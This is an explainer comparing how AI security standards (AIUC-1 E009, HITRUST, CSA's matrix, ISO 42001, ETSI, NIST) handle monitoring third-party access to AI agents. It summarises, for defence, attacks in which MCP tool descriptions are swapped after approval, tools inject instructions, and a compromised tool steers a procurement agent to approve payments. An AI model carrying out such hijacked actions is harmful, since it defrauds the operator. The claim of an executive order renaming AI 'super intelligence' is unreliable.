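# Monitoring third-party access to AI systems: what the control requires and how it fits supply-chain security

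## What the control is and whose access it covers

Companies that run AI systems give many outsiders access to them. One firm may host the model, another may store its activity logs, contractors may write its instructions, and a dozen more companies may supply its tools. Monitoring third-party access is the security control that covers these outsiders. It requires the company to know which of them can reach the AI system, record what they do there, notice when they depart from what they agreed to, and respond.

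AIUC-1, a standard for the security and reliability of AI agents, includes the control "Implement systems to monitor third-party access", according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. That wording does not define "third party" or "access", or specify how often someone has to check. Here, a third party is any person, company or piece of software outside the organisation that runs the AI system (the operator). Access is any ability to read from, write to, call or administer that system, or the data and tools connected to it. An access path is a specific means of access, such as a key or a vendor's login, and a single supplier often has several. Continuous monitoring means collecting and reviewing activity records often enough to act on them, which a yearly review does not achieve.

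### The basic terms

A control is a safeguard that a standard asks for and an auditor can test. More formally, the *security control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The looser definitions in NIST's *security control and privacy control* entry also include policies, procedures and legal measures. A contract clause that forbids a supplier to copy data is a control in that looser sense, but it cannot serve as monitoring because it produces no record of what the supplier does.

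A standard is a published set of requirements, and a certificate is an assessor's statement that an organisation, or one of its systems, met them. Sigman (2026), a manager at the audit firm Schellman, explains in *What is AIUC-1* that AIUC-1 applies to particular agent deployments, while the international standard ISO 42001 covers how a whole organisation manages AI. A company with several agents typically certifies the riskiest first, so its certificate may not cover the others.

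An AI system includes more than a model. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark describes an application that passes user inputs to a trained model, draws in data from databases or the web, and calls functions or plugins to reach outside services. A third party may have access at any of these points. An inference provider, such as Fireworks AI, runs the model and returns its outputs to paying customers. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for NIST, defines an AI agent roughly as a system that makes decisions and takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision.

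Agents increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data in this format. The agent's application fetches the server's list of tools, and the model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. The application then sends a request with the tool's name and inputs, the server carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as text. When the maintainers announced a new version of the protocol in July 2026, they put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

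A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof that a person or program has a right to enter. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each call to an API, the interface through which one program uses another. An OAuth grant is a user's permission for one application to act on their behalf in another, and the application presents a token to show that it has this permission. A non-human identity is a credential or account that belongs to software instead of a person.

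None of these tells the operator for certain who is calling. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post on agent identity, points out that anyone who obtains a static API key can use it, and that such keys usually give access to the whole service. Tokens can restrict access more narrowly, but anyone who has an ordinary bearer token can use it too.

A draft requirement from HITRUST, an American body that certifies organisations' security, lists what a log entry for an AI model should contain: the exact input, the date and time, the account that made the request, where the request came from, the exact output and the version of the model. The account field is the weak one for monitoring third-party access, because if a contractor and an employee share an account, it doesn't show which of them made the request.

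### Who the third parties are

Four groups cover nearly everyone, and they differ in what they can reach.

| Third party | Examples | Usual access path | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that host or process | Inference providers, observability services, data-labelling firms | The operator sends them data, or they hold a key to fetch it | Prompts, outputs, files, records of each run |
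| Software that connects at run time | MCP servers, plugins, other firms' agents | Tool connection, OAuth grant | Whatever the agent passes on, and the agent's next step |
| People | Contractors, a vendor's support staff, testers | Vendor login, temporary account | Code, settings, engineering environments, sometimes the model itself |
| Customers and resellers | Firms that build on the model, firms that sell it on | API key | The model, plus any data or tools that it exposes to callers |

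Suppliers that host or process data are easy to overlook because many of them never log in to the operator's systems. An observability service, which helps engineers see what their software is doing, receives traces, which are step-by-step records of a run that include the prompt, the model's answer, and each tool call with its result. A labelling firm receives samples for its staff to read and mark. The operator sends the data to both companies, so a list of people with logins would miss them. The data's readers also include AI agents. Honeycomb, an observability company whose AI strategy director is quoted in the Model Context Protocol announcement, now gets nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries from agents.

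Software that connects at run time can also influence the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that a tool can send more or less arbitrary instructions back to the model. Models also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name close to a real one. Some tools load new packages of code while they run, so the operator also gives access to the supplier's suppliers, probably without knowing who they are.

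People tend to have the deepest access. A vendor's support engineer with a standing login to an engineering environment, for example, can change what the system does for everyone. The controls on people's access also tend to be the most familiar. HITRUST's requirement covers access to engineering environments, the code that creates, trains or deploys models, and the code of agents and plugins. It calls for the least access the job needs, periodic reviews, and multi-factor authentication or similar.

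"Third-party access" has a second meaning in policy writing, where it often refers to access for independent researchers and the debate is about how much companies should grant. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, uses the phrase this way. It notes that European law already requires very large online platforms to open data to researchers, and it lists legal liability for the researchers among the risks. The two meanings are compatible, since a company can welcome outside testers and still keep a record of what they do.

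Customers are the hardest group to classify. They are outsiders who call the model, but most security standards treat them as users, under the rules for logins and acceptable use. This approach works less well for resellers, because a single key may carry requests from hundreds of end customers unknown to the operator.

When standards use the term "third party", they usually mean suppliers, and often only some of them. A draft HITRUST requirement on outside parties refers to "external commercial providers of AI system components". That description fits an inference provider but probably not a free MCP server maintained by a volunteer, although an agent may depend on the server just as heavily. According to CompliancePoint, AIUC-1's neighbouring requirement on vendor checks names providers of foundation and upstream models, whereas its monitoring requirement uses "third-party" with no qualifier.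 *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, an explainer from CraftedTrust, a vendor in this market, connects the monitoring requirement to MCP servers and outside agents that can appear while the system is running. On that reading, the requirement covers tool servers and agents, but it remains unclear whether it also covers ordinary customers.

Guidance is thinnest for external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues leave them out of the first stage of NIST's project, which focuses on agents that a company runs itself. An operator therefore has to decide whose access the control covers and document that decision. A sensible scope includes every supplier, run-time connection and outside person, plus any customers and resellers who can access more than the model's ordinary answers.

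### Supplier access, supplier security and model outputs

People often confuse monitoring third-party access with two other activities. One is reviewing a supplier's security, for example by reading its certificates, sending it a questionnaire, or asking how it stores data. The other is checking the AI's output for harmful answers or signs of an attack. All three rely on different evidence, and a good result in one is little reason to expect a good result in the others.

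The labels do not help identify this control. HITRUST, for example, files its requirement to evaluate outside AI providers under a heading about monitoring and reviewing third-party services. A separate HITRUST requirement covers monitoring the model's inputs and outputs at least monthly. Another restricts who may interact with the live model through APIs, the application, agents and plugins, with approvals, revocations and periodic reviews. This last requirement is the closest to monitoring third-party access, but restricting access and periodically reviewing who has it still falls short of monitoring what people do with it.

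In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a support agent and pays an outside service to summarise its tickets. The service holds a current security certificate and answered the retailer's questionnaire well. Its token allows it to read customer records, and it normally reads about 300 a day. One Sunday night, it uses the same token to read 40,000. The supplier review correctly found no problem in what it examined. Output monitoring also finds nothing, because the agent still answers customers accurately and politely. The retailer can detect the problem only by recording what the service reads and comparing that with what it normally reads.

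A supplier can also fail its review even though its access raises no concerns. Suppose the retailer tries a small start-up that has no certificate and answered the questionnaire poorly. The retailer gives it narrow access, a read-only token for fifty made-up tickets, and its activity is just what the retailer expected. Other problems involve no supplier, such as the agent reading one customer's address out to another, which output monitoring should catch.

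The three do use some of the same records. The log of inputs kept to spot attacks on the model may also show which outsider sent them. How often someone reads that log matters. If the retailer checked it once a month, which would meet HITRUST's minimum for inputs and outputs, four weeks could pass after that Sunday night before anyone noticed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including internal processes, rather than only its inputs and outputs.

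### What differs from ordinary vendor access

Companies have managed vendor logins for decades. Usually the company and vendor sign a contract, the IT department creates an account, and someone checks once a year that the vendor still needs it. Much of this routine carries over to AI systems, but it relies on the set of vendors changing slowly and on each vendor acting under its own name.

With agents, the set of third parties with access can change in an afternoon, because a developer can add an MCP server with a line in a settings file, without a purchase that might alert anyone. A server already in use can also change. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, describes an attack in which a server shows a harmless tool description when the user approves it and later swaps in another. As of April 2026, MCP had no built-in way to track such a change or require fresh approval. PolicyLayer knew of working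 demonstrations of the attack but no confirmed victims.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol makes the problem easier to see. Applications can subscribe to notices of changes, and each request now carries the tool's name in its header, where a gateway (a checkpoint that traffic passes through) can read it. If an agent's traffic goes through a gateway, the gateway can spot a new tool the first time the agent calls it. The announcement mentions no step for renewed approval.

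Agents also act with permissions delegated by others, which makes it harder to tell who did what. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement, gives it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor third-party tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments.

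Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into using its rights on their behalf. No alert goes off, and the audit log looks legitimate because it shows the procurement agent approving a payment, which is its job. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires no exotic technique. To catch it, the operator needs a record of both the account that made the payment and the tool whose output came just before it.

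Attribution is even harder when an agent runs on an employee's own computer, under the employee's account. NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and act with all of the user's access. If an outside plugin steers the agent, the log records the agent's actions under the employee's name. Consumers' agents are a bigger problem for the operator, since a company may struggle to tell a customer from the customer's agent when the customer has given the agent a password.

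An AI system's prompts and traces can be more sensitive than the logs of most business software, which record times, accounts and error codes. They hold whatever people typed and whatever the tools returned, which can include customer details, internal documents and working credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list prompts, company data and the API keys for connected tools among the data that accumulates in an agentic system, and they consider this data an attractive target. NIST adds that people often leave keys in plain text in configuration files and logs. An MCP server can also ask the user for more information during a task. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive data, but if a user answers with a password, it may well end up in the trace.

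An operator should therefore take into account what the logs contain when rating a supplier's access to them. If a trace contains a key to the customer database, an observability service that can "only read traces" can read the database too, as can anyone who breaks into the service. The database's own log will show a valid key in use. Fuller logs increase this exposure, and HITRUST's draft requirement to log exact inputs and outputs also requires the operator to protect and sanitise what it keeps.

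Tools may also run outside the operator's monitoring, as the six agencies note, and a compromised agent could use one to send data out unnoticed. The operator's log contains the request to the tool server and the reply, but only the supplier's own records can show what the server did with the data in between.

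## What AI security standards and certificates ask for

AIUC-1 covers outsiders' access in a single requirement, E009 ("Monitor third-party access"). A company that wants the certificate has to meet it whenever it applies to the agent under assessment. Other AI security standards tend to split the subject among requirements on suppliers, logins and logs, so an operator has to combine several of them to get the same control.

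### E009 and its controls

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1 and revises it regularly. It attached the release of 15 July 2026 to a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reproduces that release, in which the text of E009 is "Implement systems to monitor and log third-party API connections, sessions, and data access." CompliancePoint gives a shorter wording that mentions only monitoring. The July text adds logging and specifies what to log: the connections programs make through an API, the sessions people or programs open, and the data they reach. It still does not define a third party.

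AIUC divides the controls under each AIUC-1 requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". The shoulds are core controls, the expected way of meeting the requirement, whereas "should" in other standards usually marks a recommendation. The mays are supplemental controls that a company can choose to add. For example, AIUC lists human approval before an agent uses a sensitive tool as a may, which counts where a company has selected it.

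E009 has one control of each kind. The core control, E009.1, is to log third-party interactions, with metadata such as who connected, when they logged in, what they accessed, how long they stayed, which network address they came from and how heavily they used the resource. AIUC gives these fields as examples, so certified companies may record different ones.

In the earlier example, a retailer's ticket-summarising service read 40,000 customer records one Sunday night. These fields would show which token the service used, when the session began, where it came from and how much it read, but not why. Anyone who looked at the log would still see that the volume was about 133 times the usual 300.

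The supplemental control, E009.2, covers alerts on access that is unusual under the company's own detection rules. AIUC's examples are an unexpected volume of calls, a call to a part of an API outside the agreed scope, repeated failed logins by a person, and use of a credential beyond its approved purpose. Each alert goes to a responsible owner, who decides what to do. Suppose the retailer set an alert at ten times the daily norm, or 3,000 records, and the service read records at a steady rate for two hours. The alert would go off after nine minutes, before the service had read the other 37,000 records. Under the core control alone, the retailer would have the same log but no alert to prompt anyone to check it that night.

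### What is compulsory

E009 was optional when AIUC launched the standard in 2025. AIUC made it mandatory on 15 April 2026, in an update that changed or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust. The July release added E009.2. AIUC scheduled another revision for 15 October 2026, so a company preparing for an audit should take the control's wording from AIUC's public registry. The registry also lists the evidence for each control and marks which controls are mandatory.

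Even a mandatory requirement applies only if the company and its auditor decide it is in scope. According to CompliancePoint, an internal agent with little data access has fewer controls to meet than a customer-facing agent that handles sensitive data. A buyer who sees an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore check that E009 was in scope.

For an agent in scope, the July text requires logging third-party access and capturing the metadata, but it does not require alerts. E009's requirement is to "monitor and log", but the core control describes only the logging. E009 also doesn't require an inventory of third parties or include a step for cutting off their access. It sets no deadline for reading the logs, so it doesn't rule out reading them once a quarter, though an auditor could reasonably ask who reads them.

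A Cloud Security Alliance note from June 2026 probably overstated what E009 required in April. According to the note, the April text already required companies to keep an inventory of third parties and to monitor them for behavioural anomalies. But AIUC added the control on anomalies in the July release, made it supplemental and still left an inventory out of E009. Some of what the note describes does appear elsewhere in AIUC-1. For instance, a company needs a list of approved tool servers and has to watch for its own agent exceeding its limits.

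Other summaries also describe stricter requirements than the July release contains. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry for the January 2026 version, calls for companies to "continuously monitor and audit" third-party access, but neither "continuously" nor "audit" appears in the July text of E009. CraftedTrust's explainer presents verifiable agent identities and contained environments for MCP servers as expectations of the April update, while the July release lists both as measures companies "may" take. A buyer who relies on such summaries may think a supplier's certificate proves more than it does.

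Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited to assess companies, describes auditors reviewing production code, configuration and logs. For E009, they probably examine the logging settings for each connection and a sample of entries that identify a third party, a time and a resource. AIUC separately tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, written to make it misbehave. These tests reveal a good deal about the agent, but they don't show whether anyone monitors suppliers' logins.

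According to CompliancePoint, a company must repeat the technical testing at least every three months to keep its twelve-month certificate valid. The testing requirements in the July release cover attacks on the agent, harmful or out-of-scope outputs, risks that customers define, invented facts and tool calls, but not third-party access. A company could therefore stop reading its access logs a month after the audit and still pass every quarterly test for the rest of the year.

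### The requirements that E009 depends on

The log that E009 requires is of little use without several other parts of AIUC-1, which establish who may connect, whether the name in the log is correct, and what the third party agreed to.

Requirement B006, on unauthorised agent actions, has a core control that restricts the agent to approved services, APIs and MCP servers. Someone reading the log can compare it with the list of approved servers to spot a new tool server, which they might otherwise miss among thousands of entries.

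B006 also makes alerts a core control, but only for the agent's own actions. AIUC's examples include an attempt to reach an unauthorised system and an unusual pattern of connections. The retailer therefore needs some way to raise an alert if its agent calls an unapproved tool server, but the alert is supplemental if an approved supplier uses its own token to read 133 times its normal amount. This difference is hard to defend on risk alone, since a supplier's token can expose as much data as an agent can. One reason for it may be that supplier alerts are harder to set up. An operator sets its agent's limits, but it needs a record of past activity, or the supplier's help, to know what is normal for a supplier.

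Two of the supplemental safeguards under B006 matter for tool servers. One is watching MCP tool definitions for unauthorised changes after approval, which should catch the swapped descriptions that PolicyLayer warned of. The other is running code in a sandbox, a sealed environment with limits on files, networks and credentials. AIUC suggests this for code that the agent executes and for the company's own (first-party) MCP servers. A supplier's server runs on the supplier's machines, so the operator usually cannot sandbox it.

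Requirement B008 covers authentication, in which a caller proves its identity. Its core controls include scoped tokens or signed requests for calls to the model, checks on OAuth tokens for MCP connections, and mutual authentication between agents. It also covers encryption in transit and gives regular replacement of long-lived credentials as an example. E009's user identity field is only as reliable as these checks, and B008 does not expressly forbid suppliers from sharing a key.

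Individual identities for agents are a supplemental part of requirement A003, which covers limiting agents' access to data. A company can give each agent an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, grant permissions for a single subtask, and stop an agent from silently inheriting the permissions of the agent that called it. AIUC went further than its own standard in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, proposing that every agent in scope should have a unique, attributable identity and no more access than its task needs.

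Tool servers need a different kind of record because the agent contacts them, so a login log would not show what they received. Requirement D003, on unsafe tool calls, includes a core control for logging every tool call. CraftedTrust reports that the April update extended this logging to metadata about MCP tools. D003 also has controls that limit calls to approved functions and servers, check inputs before calls run, and cap how many calls or transactions the agent can make on its own.

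The operator also needs to know what access it agreed to. Under requirement E006, on vendor due diligence, a company must set criteria that include data handling, security and compliance, then assess the vendor against them and keep the evidence before approving it. But E006 covers only model providers, so it does not require the same work for an observability service or a tool server, although E009 covers their access. An operator could therefore have thorough logs of what a supplier did but no document stating what it was allowed to do. Without that document, the operator cannot write a rule against "credential use outside approved scope", which is one of AIUC's examples for E009.2.

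Contractors and support staff also fall under B007, the requirement on user privileges. It calls for restricting access to prompt logs and for reviewing who has access at least every quarter. The quarterly review is the closest AIUC-1 comes to a fixed interval for checking on outsiders, but it only covers the list of permissions. A contractor who copies the prompt logs in week two and keeps a legitimate account until week twelve would pass the review.

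Requirement E015, on logging the AI system's activity, has separate controls for storing the logs and protecting them from alteration, which E009 does not cover. AIUC makes it a core control to keep personal data from leaking through logs, with automatic redaction as one method, but treats removing credentials from logs as supplemental. Because traces can contain working keys, an operator that sends its logs to an outside service would be unwise to skip removing credentials.

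The weakest part may be the approval of new third parties. Requirement E004 lists changes that need a named approver: the choice of model, major changes to the system's instructions, the addition or removal of safeguards, changes to users' workflow, and other material changes, such as a 10% shift in test performance. The list does not mention new tool servers or suppliers. The approved lists under B006 and D003 imply that somebody approves new servers, but E004 leaves unclear who does and whether they must record the decision. AIUC's submission again goes further, advising financial institutions to treat changes to tools, APIs, credentials, hosting and critical third parties as material, and to reassess the affected controls each time.

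### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which states each control once and gives auditors different steps for different roles. The roles include the model provider, the application provider that builds a product on the model, the orchestrated service provider that combines several models and applications, and the customer. A company often has more than one role. The retailer, for instance, is a customer of its inference provider and also runs an application for its own shoppers.

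This division by role changes who has to monitor whom. Under version 1.1, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* call for an independent assessment of the whole chain, including workflows, data flows and dependency risks. The auditor checks whether past assessments covered the connected third-party models and services, and whether the assessors were independent of the vendors that supply the components. For a company whose agent depends on a dozen outside tools, this is broader than AIUC-1's due diligence on model providers, but it still reviews only the services' security and does not cover what they do with their access.

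The steps for the other roles are narrower. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* direct auditors to policies on third-party machine-learning libraries and to audit logging in the cloud systems where the model is built. For companies further down the chain, the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* set a minimum of one independent audit every 12 months and suggest that auditors look for penetration tests by outside specialists. A separate control on risk-based audits adds assessments "in response to significant changes or emerging risks". A new supplier with deep access seems to qualify as a significant change, but the company has to make that judgement itself.

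The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* include a check that procurement policies and contracts set out audit requirements for vendors. They also mention usage logs and session monitoring in almost the same terms as E009, but the purpose is to see how the customer's own employees use cloud-hosted AI tools. A customer could do all of this well and still have no record of what the vendor's support engineers do with its data.

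The AI matrix was developed from the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, which covers some of what E009 leaves out. The older matrix calls for keeping an inventory of supply-chain relationships, alerting responsible staff, and checking audit logs for activity outside the expected pattern. Someone used to those controls could easily assume that E009 also requires an inventory and anomaly monitoring, which may explain why the June note attributes both to it.

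The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* (2025) aims to help companies that already hold an AIUC-1 certificate meet the matrix by showing where the two overlap and where gaps remain. However, it maps version 1.0 of the matrix, and the comment period closed on 28 December 2025. Almost four months later, AIUC made E009 mandatory, and in July it added the control on alerts. Anyone who uses the mapping for third-party access should check that part against the current texts.

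### HITRUST's requirements

HITRUST has no single counterpart to E009, AIUC-1's core control on third-party access, but it is stricter about timing. It requires someone to check the model's inputs and outputs "on at least a monthly basis", so an assessor can ask for twelve months of proof. E009 sets no such interval.

HITRUST also specifies the log more tightly, with a fixed list of fields where AIUC-1 gives only examples. HITRUST's log records prompts and the model's responses, so an investigator could tell whether a reseller's customer was trying to extract confidential data. An AIUC-1 log records which resources someone reached and how heavily they used them, so it would be more useful for investigating a supplier that copied a database without ever sending the model a prompt.

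That example also shows the main gap in HITRUST's approach, which is that the monthly check covers only traffic to and from the model. It misses an observability service reading stored traces or a labelling firm downloading samples, because neither activity creates model inputs. HITRUST's required periodic access reviews do not close this gap because, like AIUC-1's quarterly review, they check permissions rather than what third parties do with them.

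A further requirement, from HITRUST, is that organisations watch data, models and configurations for suspicious changes. This comes closer to covering outsiders who work on the system itself. HITRUST links the requirement to guidance from the data companies Databricks and Snowflake. Databricks recommends auditing the actions people perform on datasets, and Snowflake warns about insiders who plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger) in a model. A contractor with a valid login to the training data counts as an insider for this purpose. The requirement could catch a contractor who alters that data, but perhaps not one who only reads it.

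HITRUST's scoring also covers more than whether a safeguard exists. For the requirement to evaluate outside AI providers, assessors look for a policy, reviews or tests of whether the safeguard works, and a process for dealing with the problems the organisation finds. They also determine how often the organisation applied that process. A company that evaluated every provider, found three with serious weaknesses and did nothing would score badly on applying the process. E009 includes a decision on each problem only in its supplemental control, under which every alert has to reach an owner.

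### ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI EN 304 223

ISO/IEC 42001 is a higher-level standard, used to certify an organisation's system for managing AI. One control in its annex calls for a process to keep suppliers' products and services in line with the organisation's approach to responsible AI. Another calls for the organisation to keep event logs, at least while the AI system is in use. A third covers the system's operation, including performance monitoring. None of them specifically addresses third-party access, and the organisation can leave out a control from the annex if it documents a good reason.

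A company could use these controls to build something close to E009 by identifying every supplier in its event logs and making a weekly review of those logs part of its supplier process. Another company with the same certificate might keep performance logs and send its suppliers a yearly questionnaire. A customer could not tell the difference from the certificate alone, so they have to ask for the details.

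The word "monitoring" is ambiguous here too. Drata's *Example evidence for not monitored controls ISO 42001*, a help page from a vendor of compliance software, suggests that companies upload evidence of "continuous control monitoring", such as a screenshot of their library of controls. This means checking that the company's own safeguards are in place, which a company can do every hour without ever looking at what a supplier reads with its access token.

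ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It calls for operators to log system and user actions and analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches. It also calls for developers that offer an API to outside customers or collaborators to guard against attacks through it, for example by limiting the rate of requests. Few other standards explicitly treat customers as a source of risk. Separate supply-chain provisions cover suppliers, and mainly concern whether components are secure and well documented.

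### How the texts compare

In the retailer's Sunday night incident, AIUC-1's core control would have provided a record of the 40,000 reads but no fixed date for reviewing it. Adopting E009.2 as well could have given the retailer an alert within minutes. HITRUST's monthly check would have helped only if the service had reached the records through the model. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the outcome would have depended on what the retailer had chosen to log. An operator that wants to catch this kind of misuse therefore has to set a stricter rule than any of these certificates requires, and E009.2 is a reasonable place to start.

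The table's entry on alerts for the AI Controls Matrix refers to the older cloud matrix. The Alliance's AI certification programme is called STAR for AI.

| Standard | Who must be watched | What is recorded | How often someone reviews it | Are alerts compulsory? | Does a certificate follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, E009 (July 2026) | Third parties, without a definition | API connections, sessions and data access, with metadata | No interval in E009 | No, E009.2 is supplemental | Yes, for a particular agent system, for twelve months |
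| HITRUST AI requirements | Anyone who sends the model an input | Exact input and output, time, account, origin, model version | At least monthly | No, but the monthly check for anomalies is | Yes |
| AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | Depends on the company's role | Audit logs | Independent audit at least yearly for application providers | The older cloud matrix calls for them | Yes, through STAR for AI |
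| ISO/IEC 42001 | Suppliers, by a process the organisation designs | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | The organisation decides | No | Yes, for the organisation's management system |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Users of the system, including outside API customers | System and user actions | No fixed interval | No | ETSI issues none itself |

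## How the control maps onto supply-chain and access-management frameworks

Companies gave suppliers access to their systems long before AI agents existed, and two kinds of security work developed to manage that access. Third-party risk management covers the relationship with a supplier, from choosing it and agreeing terms to reviewing its security and ending the contract. Access management controls who may log in to an account, how they prove their identity and what they may do. Different teams often run the two, so the people who manage a supplier's contract may never see its login records.

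Monitoring third-party access needs both supplier management and access management. In the retailer's case, the contract would allow the outside service to read tickets to summarise them, and the access log would show 40,000 reads on one Sunday night. Someone has to compare the two to recognise misuse. Most general security frameworks put suppliers and accounts in separate provisions and leave that comparison to the reader. Some industry-specific rules combine these provisions, and the oldest predate AIUC-1 by more than a decade.

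### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary list of security outcomes for organisations of any kind. In version 2.0, published in 2024, outcome DE.CM-06 is very close to E009. It reads "External service provider activities and services are monitored to find potentially adverse events." NIST's examples include monitoring the maintenance that providers carry out on a company's systems and monitoring cloud services for departures from expected behaviour. The CSF does not specify how or how often to monitor, and NIST does not issue a certificate for meeting the outcome.

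Most of the framework's material on suppliers is in ten other outcomes, GV.SC-01 to GV.SC-10, which cover ranking suppliers by importance, writing security into contracts, checking suppliers before signing, including them in incident plans and planning for the end of the relationship. GV.SC-07 calls for monitoring the risks a supplier poses throughout the relationship. A company could reasonably meet it by collecting a new certificate every year, whereas DE.CM-06 requires records of activity. A third heading covers accounts and permissions, with much the same outcomes for outsiders' accounts as for employees'.

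NIST is adapting the framework to AI in a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 for each of three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. DE.CM-06 gets the top priority for securing AI systems because so many organisations depend on outside providers. But the draft offers no AI-specific advice for that purpose, stating that the methods of monitoring providers "remain the same". A general note recommends logging requests, responses, metadata and relevant metrics.

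The methods remain the same for a support engineer with a vendor login, but they are less adequate for a tool server that joins an agent's workflow without an account or a contract. Megas and colleagues recognise some of this difference elsewhere in the draft. Under DE.CM-09, which covers software and the environments it runs in, they call for new monitoring of what AI does because it can write and run its own code. They also recommend tracking AI traffic separately and sorting network traffic into four groups: human, ordinary automated, internal AI and external. An investigator could then see that an agent rather than an employee had sent 500 requests to an unfamiliar address.

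The draft gives its most specific advice on AI suppliers under the purpose of using AI for defence. For GV.SC-07, it recommends continuously monitoring suppliers' models, datasets and APIs for data leaks, hostile behaviour and compromised components. For another outcome, it recommends an inventory of models, keys and agents, with their integrations and permissions. Under the purpose of securing AI systems, the draft notes that standard practices apply to both outcomes. An operator should probably use the defence advice for every agent, because a customer-support agent can leak data through a supplier's API just as a security tool can.

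GV.SC-10, which covers what happens after a contract ends, has a priority of 3 for all three purposes, and that looks too low. A former supplier's key may still work, and nobody has much reason to check it.

The comment period closed in January 2026. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists three working sessions in April and May and the status "Reviewing Comments", so operators still have only the preliminary draft to work from. The new name follows a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

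### SP 800-53 and its relatives

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, now in its fifth revision. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies do so voluntarily. A companion document groups the controls into default sets, called baselines, for systems where a breach would cause low, moderate or high harm. Eight controls come closest to monitoring third-party access.

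| Control | What the organisation has to do | What it watches | Default for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2(12), atypical account use | Monitor accounts for unusual use and report it to named staff | Accounts | High |
| AC-17(1), remote access | Monitor and control remote access by automated means | Remote connections | Moderate and high |
| AC-20, external systems | Set terms for using outside systems, or prohibit them | Nothing directly | All |
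| MA-4, remote maintenance | Approve, monitor and record the work, then end the session | Maintenance sessions | All |
| PS-7, outside personnel | Set rules for providers' staff and have providers report departures | Providers' compliance | All |
| SA-9, outside services | Set security requirements and check compliance on an ongoing basis | Providers' controls | All |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Look for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use | The organisation's system | All |
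| SR-6, supplier reviews | Review suppliers' risks at an interval the organisation chooses | Suppliers | Moderate and high |

NIST's AC-2(12), which covers alerts on unusual account use, is almost the same as E009.2, AIUC-1's optional control on alerts. NIST makes AC-2(12) a default only for high-impact systems, so it is optional for most organisations in that older catalogue too.

MA-4 covers the most steps. It requires approval, monitoring, strong authentication, a record and a definite end to the session, even on low-impact systems. However, it applies only to remote maintenance and diagnostics, so it would cover a vendor's engineer who repairs the retailer's database for an hour, but not an outside service that reads customer records from the same database all day.

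SA-9 requires ongoing monitoring of whether the provider complies with agreed security requirements, but this may produce no record of what the provider reads. PS-7 requires the supplier to report personnel changes, which logs may not reveal. If a supplier's engineer changes jobs and a colleague keeps using the same account, the activity may look normal, and the operator will learn of the change only if the supplier reports it.

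AC-20 has the widest scope. *AC-20*, an explainer from the security vendor UpGuard, lists contractors' laptops, cloud applications and partner portals among the outside systems that need terms and trust boundaries. A remote MCP server seems to fit too, because an agent sends it the company's data. The control covers the terms for using such a server, while other controls cover monitoring whether people follow them.

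A company could follow the references in the Cyber AI Profile closely and end up with thorough files on its providers but no alerts on their accounts. For DE.CM-06, the outcome on providers, the profile by Megas and colleagues lists five SP 800-53 controls (CA-7, PS-7, SA-4, SA-9 and SI-4). Only SI-4 directly concerns monitoring activity. CA-7, for example, covers ongoing checks of the organisation's own controls, and SA-4 covers what to require when buying a system or service. AC-2, the parent control of AC-2(12), is listed under the outcomes on networks and staff but not under DE.CM-06.

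SP 800-53 also leaves many values for the organisation to set. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces SP 800-53's rules on logging. The first rule doesn't specify how often an organisation must review its logging policy, and FedRAMP doesn't either. Two companies can therefore apply the same control with very different effort, so a buyer has to ask what values each one chose.

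SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk, connects suppliers and accounts better than the CSF does. It goes through SP 800-53 and adds supply-chain advice to individual controls. On account management, for instance, it notes that the control helps trace actions to people in the supply chain. It also advises against letting contractors' accounts outlast their contracts, which gives the security team a reason to read the contract. The guide still assumes that the third party has an account.

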